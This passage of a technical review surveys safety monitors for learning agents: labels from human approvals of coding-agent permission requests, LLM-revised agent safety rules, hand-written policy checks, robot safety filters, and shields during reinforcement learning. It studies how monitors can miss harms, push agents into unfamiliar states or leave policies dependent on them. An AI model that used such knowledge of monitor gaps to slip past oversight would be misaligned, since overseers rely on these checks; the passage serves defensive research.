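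Ma and colleagues propose collecting labels from ordinary use by recording which actions people approve or reject. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and warns that this kind of review can become a habit. If someone approves a dangerous command without reading it, AutoSpec would treat a correct alarm as false and might add an exception for it. The experiments did not test this risk because they used labels that people had assigned deliberately.

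An AI model can also do the labelling. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used one model to judge an agent's runs, diagnose the failures and revise the agent's instructions, safety rules, tool permissions and notes on past failures. A revision was kept only if safety improved and task performance did not fall. Although the method learned from only 15 tasks, its revisions also reduced harm on AgentHarm, a separate test of harmful requests. The harm score there was 51.9 per cent without protection, 19.8 per cent with the initial safeguards and 9.8 per cent after the revisions, so most of the improvement came from what people had written before the learning began.

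The learned rules depend on what the labeller considers harmful. In one case, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app to their phone, and the agent tried to install one. The benchmark counted this as unsafe, so the new rule lets the agent recommend apps but not install them. A user who wanted the app might consider it a false alarm whenever the rule blocked an installation.

### Fixed checks that raise task success

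A monitor can block actions without making an agent less useful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using four checks for a simulated airline agent. They wrote the checks by hand from the airline's policy rather than learning them from demonstrations. The agent's software tools carried out any correctly formatted request, even if the policy forbade it, and 78 per cent of failures produced no error message. Before each change to a booking, the checks compared the request with the policy and the database. If a request was blocked, the agent received a reason and could try something else.

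The checks raised the task success of the small model GPT-4o mini from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. Repeating the test with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement. On tasks where a check blocked something, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent, while the change on the other tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. In a retail simulation whose tools already rejected many forbidden requests, similar checks brought no improvement.

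The checks differed greatly in quality. By the researchers' measure, the cancellation check correctly blocked all 161 of the requests it stopped, while the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42 cases. The measure counts a block as correct if the benchmark's model solution does not contain the blocked action, so it has the same weakness as rules learned only from good conduct.

Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the checks on the same set of tasks, so the results may not fully carry over to new tasks. Part of the gain may also come from the explanation given with each block, and a monitor that silently replaces actions would not provide one.

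### Harms that nobody has labelled

Labels can correct a rule only where someone has recognised the harm. AutoSpec builds its rules from a library of 16 to 24 predicates per domain. If no predicate describes a danger, no combination of them can detect it. Ma and colleagues point out that the errors remaining after the last revision show where the library needs a new predicate. But those errors don't include unsafe runs that everyone has labelled safe, or dangers that have not yet occurred.

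SECURE's network has a similar gap, because it gives every state a value, including states unlike any it was trained on. Suppose the demonstrations show how close the delivery cart may come to shelves and people, but none includes a wet floor. The network might give a positive value to a fast turn on a wet floor, and the shield would allow it. The dynamics model would not help if it assumed the floor was dry.

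A monitor can guard against some unlabelled harms by treating unfamiliar states as failures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that this helps most when the training data cover the real failures poorly. With few recordings, a filter with this precaution remained robust, while one without it became unreliable. However, the precaution might stop the cart on the harmless outer loop as well as on the wet floor.

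## How interventions take an imitating agent into unfamiliar states

Unfamiliar states are a problem for the agent's policy as well as its monitor. Suppose the delivery cart runs on a policy cloned from an operator who always drove down the middle of the aisle. A box sticks out from the right-hand shelf, and the monitor steers the cart left to avoid it. The cart passes the box safely but ends up close to the left-hand shelf and pointing towards it. No recording contains such a state, so the policy's action there is little better than a guess. If the cart keeps steering left, the monitor has to intervene again, and the second correction may lead to another state that the operator never visited.

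Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use the term intervention-induced covariate shift for cases where a monitor's interventions take the policy into states missing from its demonstrations. Ordinary distribution shift starts with the policy's own mistakes, but this kind can occur even if the policy copies the expert perfectly in every recorded state, because the monitor causes it.

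### How imitation errors accumulate

Small errors can build up in a similar way without a monitor. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the classic result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. Let ε be the probability that policy π chooses a different action from the expert E, averaged over the states that the expert visits in an episode of T steps. The cost of each step must lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of harm does. Then

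H(π) ≤ H(E) + T²ε,

where H is the expected number of harmful events. The policy has T chances to make a first mistake, which gives one factor of T. After that mistake it may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode and do harm at every step, which gives the other. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows 40 additional harmful events. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the figure would be 0.2. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost really does grow with T².

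The cost grows more slowly if the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. Let ε now measure the policy's error on the states it reaches itself, and suppose that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound then becomes H(E) + uTε. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, collects training data from these states. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far.

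Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary behaviour cloning can also avoid the quadratic growth. For a given accuracy, the number of recordings it needs grows only in proportion to T under four conditions:

- the training minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of −log π(a | s) over the recorded actions;
- the set of policies the learner can represent includes the expert's;
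- the learner uses the same parameters at every time step;
- the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen with longer episodes when measured as a share of the possible reward.

All of these results describe a policy that acts alone. Even if a policy has ε = 0 in the expert's states, the first bound does not limit what happens after a monitor moves the agent out of those states. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same states.

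### Small corrections and large detours

Many monitors choose the safe action closest to the agent's own, but small changes to actions can add up to a large change in behaviour. Suppose the cart is driving down an aisle at 2 m/s and a pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead. Adding a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s for five seconds takes the cart past the pedestrian with a metre to spare. Stopping for three seconds until the pedestrian walks on changes the cart's velocity by 2 m/s, ten times as much. But stopping keeps the cart on its path, so it can then continue as before, whereas steering leaves it a metre off its path, in a part of the aisle where the operator never drove.

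The comparison depends on how the designer measures fidelity. If the designer uses distance from the operator's position at the same moment, the stopped cart does worse, because it is 6 metres behind schedule while the steered cart is only 1 metre to the side. If the policy's input includes the cart's speed, standing still in the middle of an aisle may itself be an unfamiliar state.

Minimal corrections can also cause trouble when no state is unfamiliar to the agent. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study controllers that would reach their goal from any starting point without a filter. Suppose such a controller steers a robot towards a goal behind a round pillar, and at the pillar's edge the filter removes only the part of the velocity that points into it. A robot that arrives slightly left or right of centre slides around that side,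 but one that arrives exactly head-on stops, because its entire velocity points into the pillar and is removed.

Mestres and colleagues prove that, for motion in a plane and under certain technical conditions, a filter around a bounded obstacle always creates at least one such stopping point. At the round pillar, only a robot that approaches head-on gets stuck, but other obstacles can trap robots from a region of starting points. Changing how early the filter reacts does not remove the stopping points. Filters can also make a robot circle forever or drift away without limit, although suitable settings can prevent both in a plane.

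*Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) describes a related problem in aircraft control. A filter kept the aircraft's pitch rate within its limits but changed how the controlled aircraft behaved, and the original controller's robustness guarantees no longer held.

### Braking along the intended path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built a filter that changes how fast a robot moves but not where it goes. The filter, PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), guards diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and generate a short sequence of actions at a time by gradually turning random noise into commands. It works as follows:

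1. It computes a smooth trajectory through the positions that the policy intends to reach.
2. It takes the next short stretch of this trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
3. It calculates everywhere that nearby people or objects could be in the meantime, given their maximum speed and the error in the measurements.
4. If the robot would stay safe throughout, it executes the stretch. Otherwise, it performs the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

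The robot can therefore always stop safely, as long as the assumed limits on speed and measurement error hold. In experiments with a real robot, Römer and colleagues also left speed out of the policy's input so that slowing down would not create an unfamiliar state.

The experiments compared PACS with a filter based on control barrier functions, which can push the robot off its path. In three simulated tasks, with 100 runs each, the robot lifted or placed objects while a ball moved around the table. In the sorting task, with 30 runs per method, a real robot arm put red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones. The results table shows how often the robot completed each task.

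| Task | No safety filter | Barrier function filter | PACS, no contact allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (simulated) | 92% | 11% | 97% |
| Can (simulated) | 83% | 0% | 80% |
| Square (simulated) | 34% | 0% | 30% |
| Sorting (real robot) | 77% | 43% | 80% |

Without a filter, every sorting run broke the safety limit. PACS removed these violations without reducing task success. In the recorded paths, the barrier function filter often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy had difficulty bringing it back.

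Braking along the path may not explain the whole difference. A version of PACS that planned a separate trajectory for each action, instead of one for the whole sequence, completed 41 per cent of the simulated tasks on average, compared with 69 per cent for the full version. Leaving speed out of the policy's input may also matter less than Römer and colleagues suggest. In simulation, the input included the arm's last two positions, which indicate its speed, yet braking barely reduced task completion.

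*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies the same principle to driving. Its filter keeps the planned steering and adjusts only the speed. In simulated traffic situations where the unfiltered planner always crashed, the method reduced the collision rate to 10.29 per cent, compared with 79.29 per cent for a filter that could also change the steering. During one left turn, that second filter avoided a collision by swerving the car into the oncoming lane.

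Ku and Lyu's method corrects the plan repeatedly while the planner is generating it. When they corrected it only once, at the end, the collision rate was 16.91 per cent, so most of the improvement did not depend on repeated correction. They also warn that emergency braking can be dangerous in dense traffic. Their proof that a safe speed always exists relies on the car being able to stop, but it does not account for the movement of other vehicles, which could hit a stationary car.

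Braking also fails if the obstacle never moves. If a pallet lies across the cart's path, a monitor that can only adjust speed will make the cart wait indefinitely. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work.

### Demonstrations that prepare the policy for detours

Huang and colleagues let the filter push the robot off its path, and they prepare the policy for what follows. Their method, InteR-VLA, is for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They tested two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path, and a barrier function filter kept the arm away from it.

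Each model was trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task plus 150 more from one of three sets. In the ordinary set, the demonstrator took the direct path, with obstacles nearby but never in the way. In the varied set, the demonstrator took curved paths or kept to the left or right, although there were no obstacles. In the avoidance set, an obstacle blocked the direct path and the demonstrator went over it or around either side. The table shows task success over 20 runs.

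| Task and model | Ordinary set, no filter | Ordinary set, filter | Varied set, filter | Avoidance set, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The robot hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. After ordinary training, the filter usually prevented the robot from finishing the task. Training on the varied set restored most or all of the lost success, and in three of the four cases the robot succeeded more often than it had without a filter. This set contained no obstacles, so the improvement did not come from learning to avoid them.

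The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still completed the sponge task in 50 per cent of runs after varied training and 60 per cent after avoidance training, compared with 5 per cent after ordinary training. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. A model trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary demonstrations with the drawer closed the drawer safely in 65 per cent of runs.

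π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the varied demonstrations. Without the filter, it avoided collisions in 80 per cent of sponge runs after this training and 65 per cent after avoidance training. With obstacles unlike those in the training data, these figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent.

Huang and colleagues support their approach with a short proof. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in the additional ones, and p_S the distribution that the robot meets when the filter is running. If β is the share of additional demonstrations, then

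TV(mixture, p_S) ≤ (1 − β) · TV(p₀, p_S) + β · TV(p_ν, p_S),

where TV is the total variation distance. The combined data are therefore closer to the states met in use whenever the additional demonstrations are closer to them than the ordinary ones. With β = 0.75 and distances of 0.9 and 0.5, the distance falls from 0.9 to at most 0.6. But a designer cannot check this condition in advance, because p_S depends on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. The proof also holds p_S fixed, although retraining the policy changes it.

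Another remedy is to train the policy with the filter in place. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), this teaches the policy to avoid unnecessary overrides.

### What a correction costs

A correction can affect the agent's path and its task separately, as four cases with the delivery cart illustrate.

| What happens | Keeps to the demonstrated path | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|
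| The cart waits for a pedestrian, then drives on | Yes | Yes |
| The cart steers around a box, then returns to the middle of the aisle | No | Yes |
| The cart waits behind a pallet that nobody moves | Yes | No |
| The cart steers around a box and gets lost among the shelves | No | No |

If the policy is already safe and the monitor does not intervene, the monitor does not affect performance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* tests this with the bag of sweets, using a strong and a weak imitation policy, each trained on 100 demonstrations. In the strong policy's demonstrations, a person grasped the open bag around the middle. In the weak policy's demonstrations, a person lifted the bag by its closed end, which was safe only because the opening was sealed on the inside.

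The filter in that study uses camera images to predict the effects of an action. If the predicted outcome is too close to a state in which a spill is unavoidable, a separate safety policy takes over. The filter prevented most of the weak policy's spills, and three of the remaining four involved a single sweet. The strong policy grasped and lifted the bag in all 15 runs with or without the filter. It rarely came close to a spill, so the test does not show whether it could have recovered from a correction. The spill counts also do not show how often the weak policy still lifted the bag.

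A simulated task in the same study shows that a badly set threshold can stop a robot from finishing its task while adding little safety. The robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Its policy came from reinforcement learning, so imitation did not cause any of the failures. Without a filter, it succeeded in 64 per cent of 50 runs and knocked over a block in the rest. The new filter raised success to 80 per cent. An alternative filter, which limited the estimated risk to 0.1, achieved 68 per cent. Tightening that limit to 0.05 reduced the accident rate only from 28 to 22 per cent, and success fell to 8 per cent because the robot usually failed to finish.

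Leaving the path does little harm if the agent can recover from wherever the correction takes it. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) proves this for a drone whose controller always steers back towards a reference path. The drone's eventual distance from the path is at most proportional to the largest correction, and once the filter stops intervening, the distance shrinks to zero exponentially.

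Cao and Borrelli give an example from simulated car racing. Their expert was a controller that repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the car. It averaged 5.171 seconds per lap but broke a safety limit in 31 of 120 episodes. A filter removed all the violations and increased the lap time by about 1 per cent, to 5.219 seconds. Unlike a cloned policy, this expert can plan from a state it has never been in. A neural network cloned from the filtered expert still broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes when it drove without a filter.

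### What carries over to learned rules

None of the filters in the three robot-arm studies learned its rules from an expert's demonstrations alone. PACS calculates where people could move, Huang and colleagues' filter uses the obstacle's measured shape, and the filter for the bag of sweets learned from labelled spills and other recordings. The first two filters do not depend on the policy's training data. When a correction took Huang and colleagues' robot into unfamiliar states, the robot failed at the task but did not hit the obstacle.

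A monitor with rules learned from demonstrations may lose this protection if the policy was learned from the same recordings, because both have to extrapolate when a correction takes the agent outside that data. The third filter had a similar weakness. It prevented spills from bags of other colours but failed with two kinds of sweets in stiffer bags, which behaved differently from the bags in its training data.

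Learned rules also have an advantage, because they replace the agent's action with one the expert usually took in similar states. Where the recordings are dense, this should tend to keep the agent near them. This is less likely if the policy and the rules come from different experts. If the cart's policy copies an operator who steers around obstacles, but its rules come from one who brakes, the monitor could stop the cart halfway through a turn, in a position neither operator recorded.

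The Karlsruhe method also has difficulty with varied demonstrations. If an expert goes left, right and over an obstacle equally often, no action has a confidence above about 0.33 where the paths divide. The filter requires at least 0.95, so it would produce no rule there. A designer could learn the rules from more uniform recordings and use the varied ones only to train the policy, but the monitor would then override many of the detours the policy had learned.

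## Monitoring during training and monitoring only in use

If the delivery cart trains with its braking rule switched on, it brakes near obstacles from the first day, even while its policy is poor. If the monitor runs only at deployment, the cart has to make its mistakes in a simulator or on an empty test floor, but it learns their consequences. Pranger and Könighofer consider early protection a benefit because a shielded agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error. But this protection can also produce a policy that is safe only while the monitor is running.

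### What the learner records when the monitor steps in

Suppose the cart proposes to go straight at an obstacle and the monitor makes it brake. The reward and the next state then result from braking, and the learner has to credit them to some action. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes four methods. The learner can credit the proposed action, credit the proposed action and subtract a penalty, credit the executed action, or make two updates, one penalising the proposed action and one crediting the executed action.

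In this example, the learner loses 1 point for braking, because of the delay, 100 points for a collision, and 10 points for an intervention if it penalises interventions. The table gives the learner's estimates after it has proposed both actions many times. The estimates start at 0 and count only the immediate reward.

| What the learner credits | Going straight | Braking | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
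| Proposed action | −1 | −1 | Either |
| Proposed action, with penalty | −11 | −1 | Braking |
| Executed action | 0 (never tried) | −1 | Going straight |
| Both | −11 | −1 | Braking |

Without the monitor, going straight would be worth −100, but the table doesn't include this value. A learner that credits its proposed actions gives going straight the same value as braking, because the monitor always replaces it with braking. A learner that credits executed actions never gets data about going straight, so its estimate stays at the initial 0, which is higher than its estimate for braking. Both carts drive safely with the monitor on and may crash at the first obstacle without it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, even for learners that receive a penalty, because their final policy isn't guaranteed to be free of unsafe actions.

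The choice between crediting the proposed action and the executed one also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy methods learn from actions chosen by the current policy, so *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests crediting the proposed action. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, so the executed action may suit them better.

If a monitor removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, no action is replaced, so there is no question of which action to credit. The monitor still affects what the agent learns, however. Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, moves its estimate for each action towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state. With this monitor, the maximum covers only the actions permitted in s′, so Q-learning estimates the value of acting with the monitor in place. A cart could learn to approach shelves at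 speed because the monitor will rule out every action except braking in time.

The survey also warns that an agent cannot learn properly if the monitor leaves it only one or a few actions, because the agent cannot compare those actions with others. The Karlsruhe rules always leave exactly one action, so a cart that trained under them would learn nothing about the alternatives in the states the rules cover.

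Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some algorithms learn as if overrides did not exist, while others change their behaviour to avoid them. Q-learning ignores overrides, and learns the policy that would be best without them, if it updates the value of the action that was executed and takes its maximum over all actions, including blocked ones. But the proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state again and again, and a monitor that always blocks the same action prevents this.

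### Taking the shield away

Könighofer and colleagues measured this dependence in their Snake study. They trained four agents for 270,000 steps each, with rewards that encouraged them to take risks by cutting off the opponent. One agent had no shield, and one had a shield that blocked moves with a collision risk above 0.01. The other two had shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 that also gave the learner a penalty of 100 for every blocked move. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 0.01 shield.

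| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 / 95.97 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.06 / 93.26 |
| Shield with penalties, 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.28 / 97.50 |
| Shield with penalties, 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.05 / 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed almost equally well and never lost through a collision. With it off, the agent that had trained without a shield won 43 fewer games, and the agent that had trained under the plain shield won 208 fewer. Penalties at the same threshold closed less than half of the gap between those two agents. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that agents learned less from the penalties than from real crashes because a penalty comes at the move that might lead to a collision, several steps before the collision itself. The study seems to have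 tested only one trained agent per condition, so the exact differences may be partly due to chance.

Shielded training had the opposite effect in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022). The agents moved through six partially observable grid worlds. Some trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then continued without it. Over 5,000 episodes, agents that never had a shield averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards. Agents that lost the shield suddenly averaged 1,867 and 502. Agents whose shield was applied with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0 averaged 27 and 5.

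The agents in the grid worlds could keep learning after they lost the shield, whereas the Snake agents lost it only for the test. The grid worlds also offered little reward to learn from. In one, an unshielded agent acting at random reached the goal about 1 per cent of the time, so early shielding helped agents find the goal at all. Removing the shield gradually then exposed them to a few of their own errors at a time. This still allowed some violations. Carr and colleagues recommend gradual removal when the shield is overly cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical to safety.

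### A monitor that spoils a plan

Adding a monitor to a finished policy causes a different problem, because the policy may rely on actions that the monitor forbids. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) demonstrates this with a small version of Pac-Man. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food and loses if the ghost catches it. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can also eat the ghost for 200 points. Neufeld's hand-written norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent and define eating the ghost as a breach. A theorem prover uses these norms to derive which actions are forbidden in each state, and the monitor removes those actions.

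Neufeld also taught the norms to some agents. During their training, the theorem prover only checked each action against the norms, and each violation subtracted 1 point from a separate score. The agent either weighed this score against its game score or gave it priority. Two algorithms for combining the scores produced identical results. All agents trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games.

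| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary training, monitor in use | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Taught the norms | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Taught the norms, monitor in use | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The monitor stopped the forbidden acts, but the ordinary agent won almost a third fewer games with it. Neufeld compares this agent to a car that finds out a road is private only when it reaches the gate and has to turn back, though it could have taken another route from the start. Agents that had learned the norms planned such routes, but without the monitor they still ate a ghost in roughly one game in seven.

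The drop in wins did not recur in a larger maze with two ghosts, where the ordinary agent won 90.8 per cent of games without the monitor and 91.1 per cent with it. Its score fell from 1,545.91 to 1,216.41, about the amount expected from losing the 200-point bonus for each ghost eaten. The monitored agent still ate 0.043 ghosts per game because it sometimes got trapped between the two ghosts with no permitted move. An agent that had learned the norms ate 0.034 per game without the monitor and 0.021 with it. In this maze, the algorithm that gave the norms strict priority over the game made Pac-Man stay at its starting point, where it could not break them.

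### Training a policy with its filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes S2C, a method that uses the same filter during training and use. The filter first learns to keep a four-legged robot safe against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The task policy then trains in a simulator that runs every proposed action through this filter. The policy receives no description of the filter and no penalty when the filter overrides it. It learns only from how well the filtered actions work, so training discourages proposals that the filter would change into less effective actions.

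The robots played a game in which each tries to cross the other's line and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In another version, one robot attacks and the other defends. For comparison, the researchers trained policies with four other safety methods and tested each with and without the filter. One method ends the episode at a violation, one subtracts a fixed penalty, and the other two, CPO and a Lagrangian method, train the policy to keep violations within a set limit. The arrows in the table show the effect of adding the filter only in use, not during training.

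| Training | Wins, symmetric game | Safe episodes, symmetric game | Wins, attack and defence | Safe episodes, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |
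| S2C, filter throughout | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |

The late filter usually made the robots safer, but in attack and defence it reduced the wins of three of the four policies, much as the monitor had in the small Pac-Man game. The researchers explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play. S2C won most often in both games and in a small test on a real robot against a person, where it achieved its aim in 7 of 10 trials in each role.

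The tests did not include the S2C policy without its filter, so they cannot show how much the policy depends on the filter. Even with the filter, about one episode in ten ended in a violation.

### Corrected actions as training targets

Cao and Borrelli want to discard the filter after training. Cloning the filtered expert did not produce a safe policy in their racing simulation, so their method also corrects the actions the policy proposes. After each imitation step, up to eight safety steps move the policy's actions towards the nearest ones that the filter accepts, and the method recomputes these targets before every step. The filter accepts an action if a backup controller could then keep the car on the track for 15 steps. The method gathers its training data with DAgger, so the data depend on which states the policy reaches.

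Without a filter, the finished policies broke the limits in 7 of 720 episodes (1.0 per cent) and averaged 5.139 seconds per lap. Policies that had learned only from the expert broke them in 15.3 per cent of episodes and averaged 5.144 seconds. Adding a safety penalty to the imitation objective instead gave a rate of 5.8 per cent at the best of five penalty weights. The rate was also higher with only one correction step (11.7 per cent) and with targets that stayed fixed during each block of steps (6.1 per cent).

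The corrections seem to work mainly by changing which states the policy visits during training. The filter changed the policy's action in only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states used for the safety steps. Cao and Borrelli also trained new policies by plain cloning, and those trained on data collected by a corrected policy broke the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for those trained on data from an uncorrected policy. The corrected policy had drifted into fewer states where the only example was the expert's own risky driving.

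### Keeping the monitor or teaching its rules

A guarantee for a monitored agent covers the policy and the monitor together, so it no longer holds if the monitor is removed. Cao and Borrelli's analysis covers only the states in the training data, and they still call a runtime filter a sensible fallback. In the Snake study, every agent did better with the shield than without it, including the one that had learned from its own crashes.

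A policy that has learned the rules needs fewer interventions, so interventions put it in unfamiliar states less often. It is also less likely to break the rules if the monitor fails or responds late. The Snake shield computes risks during play and has no guaranteed maximum computing time. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second in the tests, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues therefore restrict the method to tasks in which the agent can wait.

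The Pac-Man results suggest that when the rules are right, it is best to teach them to the agent and also keep the monitor. Designers can find out how much a policy still depends on its monitor by running the policy in simulation with the monitor off.

### When a learned rule is wrong

The case for monitoring during training is weaker when the rules are learned from demonstrations, because some of the rules will be wrong. Shperberg and colleagues point out that applying a shield during training assumes the shield is accurate, and that errors in it can block the best safe action. The cart's rule to keep left in the marked corridor even when a pedestrian is ahead is an example of such an error.

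Suppose a cart trained without a monitor has learned to swerve for pedestrians. A monitor with the faulty rule then overrides the swerve, and the cart hits a pedestrian. The designer can trace the collision to the monitor because the log records a proposed swerve and an intervention just before the impact. Once the designer deletes the rule, the cart swerves for pedestrians again.

Suppose the cart trains under the faulty rule, with a penalty of 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an intervention. Whatever the cart proposes, the monitor makes it keep left, and it hits the pedestrian. If the learner credits the outcome to the proposed action, swerving gets an estimate of −1,000, the same as keeping left. If the learner also subtracts the intervention penalty, swerving falls to −1,010, and the cart learns to prefer driving into the pedestrian. Using the monitor's corrections as imitation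 targets would teach it the same thing directly. Crediting only the executed action is less harmful, because keeping left gets the −1,000 and swerving remains untested.

Once a policy has learned to follow a faulty rule, it no longer triggers interventions, so the monitor's log doesn't show the error. Deleting the rule from the monitor doesn't change the policy. The designer has to notice the fault in some other way and retrain the cart.

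With Neufeld's training method, the agent can in principle learn more easily to break a rule when following it would be worse, because it carries out its own choices and the rule only affects its score. The cart would lose 10 points for breaking the rule by swerving and 1,000 for the collision if it kept left, so it would learn to swerve. This works only if the rule does not have strict priority over the reward. The cart also has to hit pedestrians during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

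Correcting a rule also requires evidence about the actions it forbids. Brorholt and colleagues, who keep revising their shield from new data, note that the agent has to explore beyond the actions the shield currently allows, so safety and exploration conflict. For example, if a monitor never lets the cart swerve in the corridor, no data can be collected there to show that swerving is safe.

Retraining may not be enough even when the designer knows what to change. In the larger Pac-Man maze, Neufeld added a norm that permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The monitored agent, which had not learned the norms, ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. An agent trained on the revised norms kept avoiding both because its inputs did not distinguish the ghosts by colour. It learned the exception only after Neufeld gave it separate inputs for the two ghosts, and it still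 ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games.
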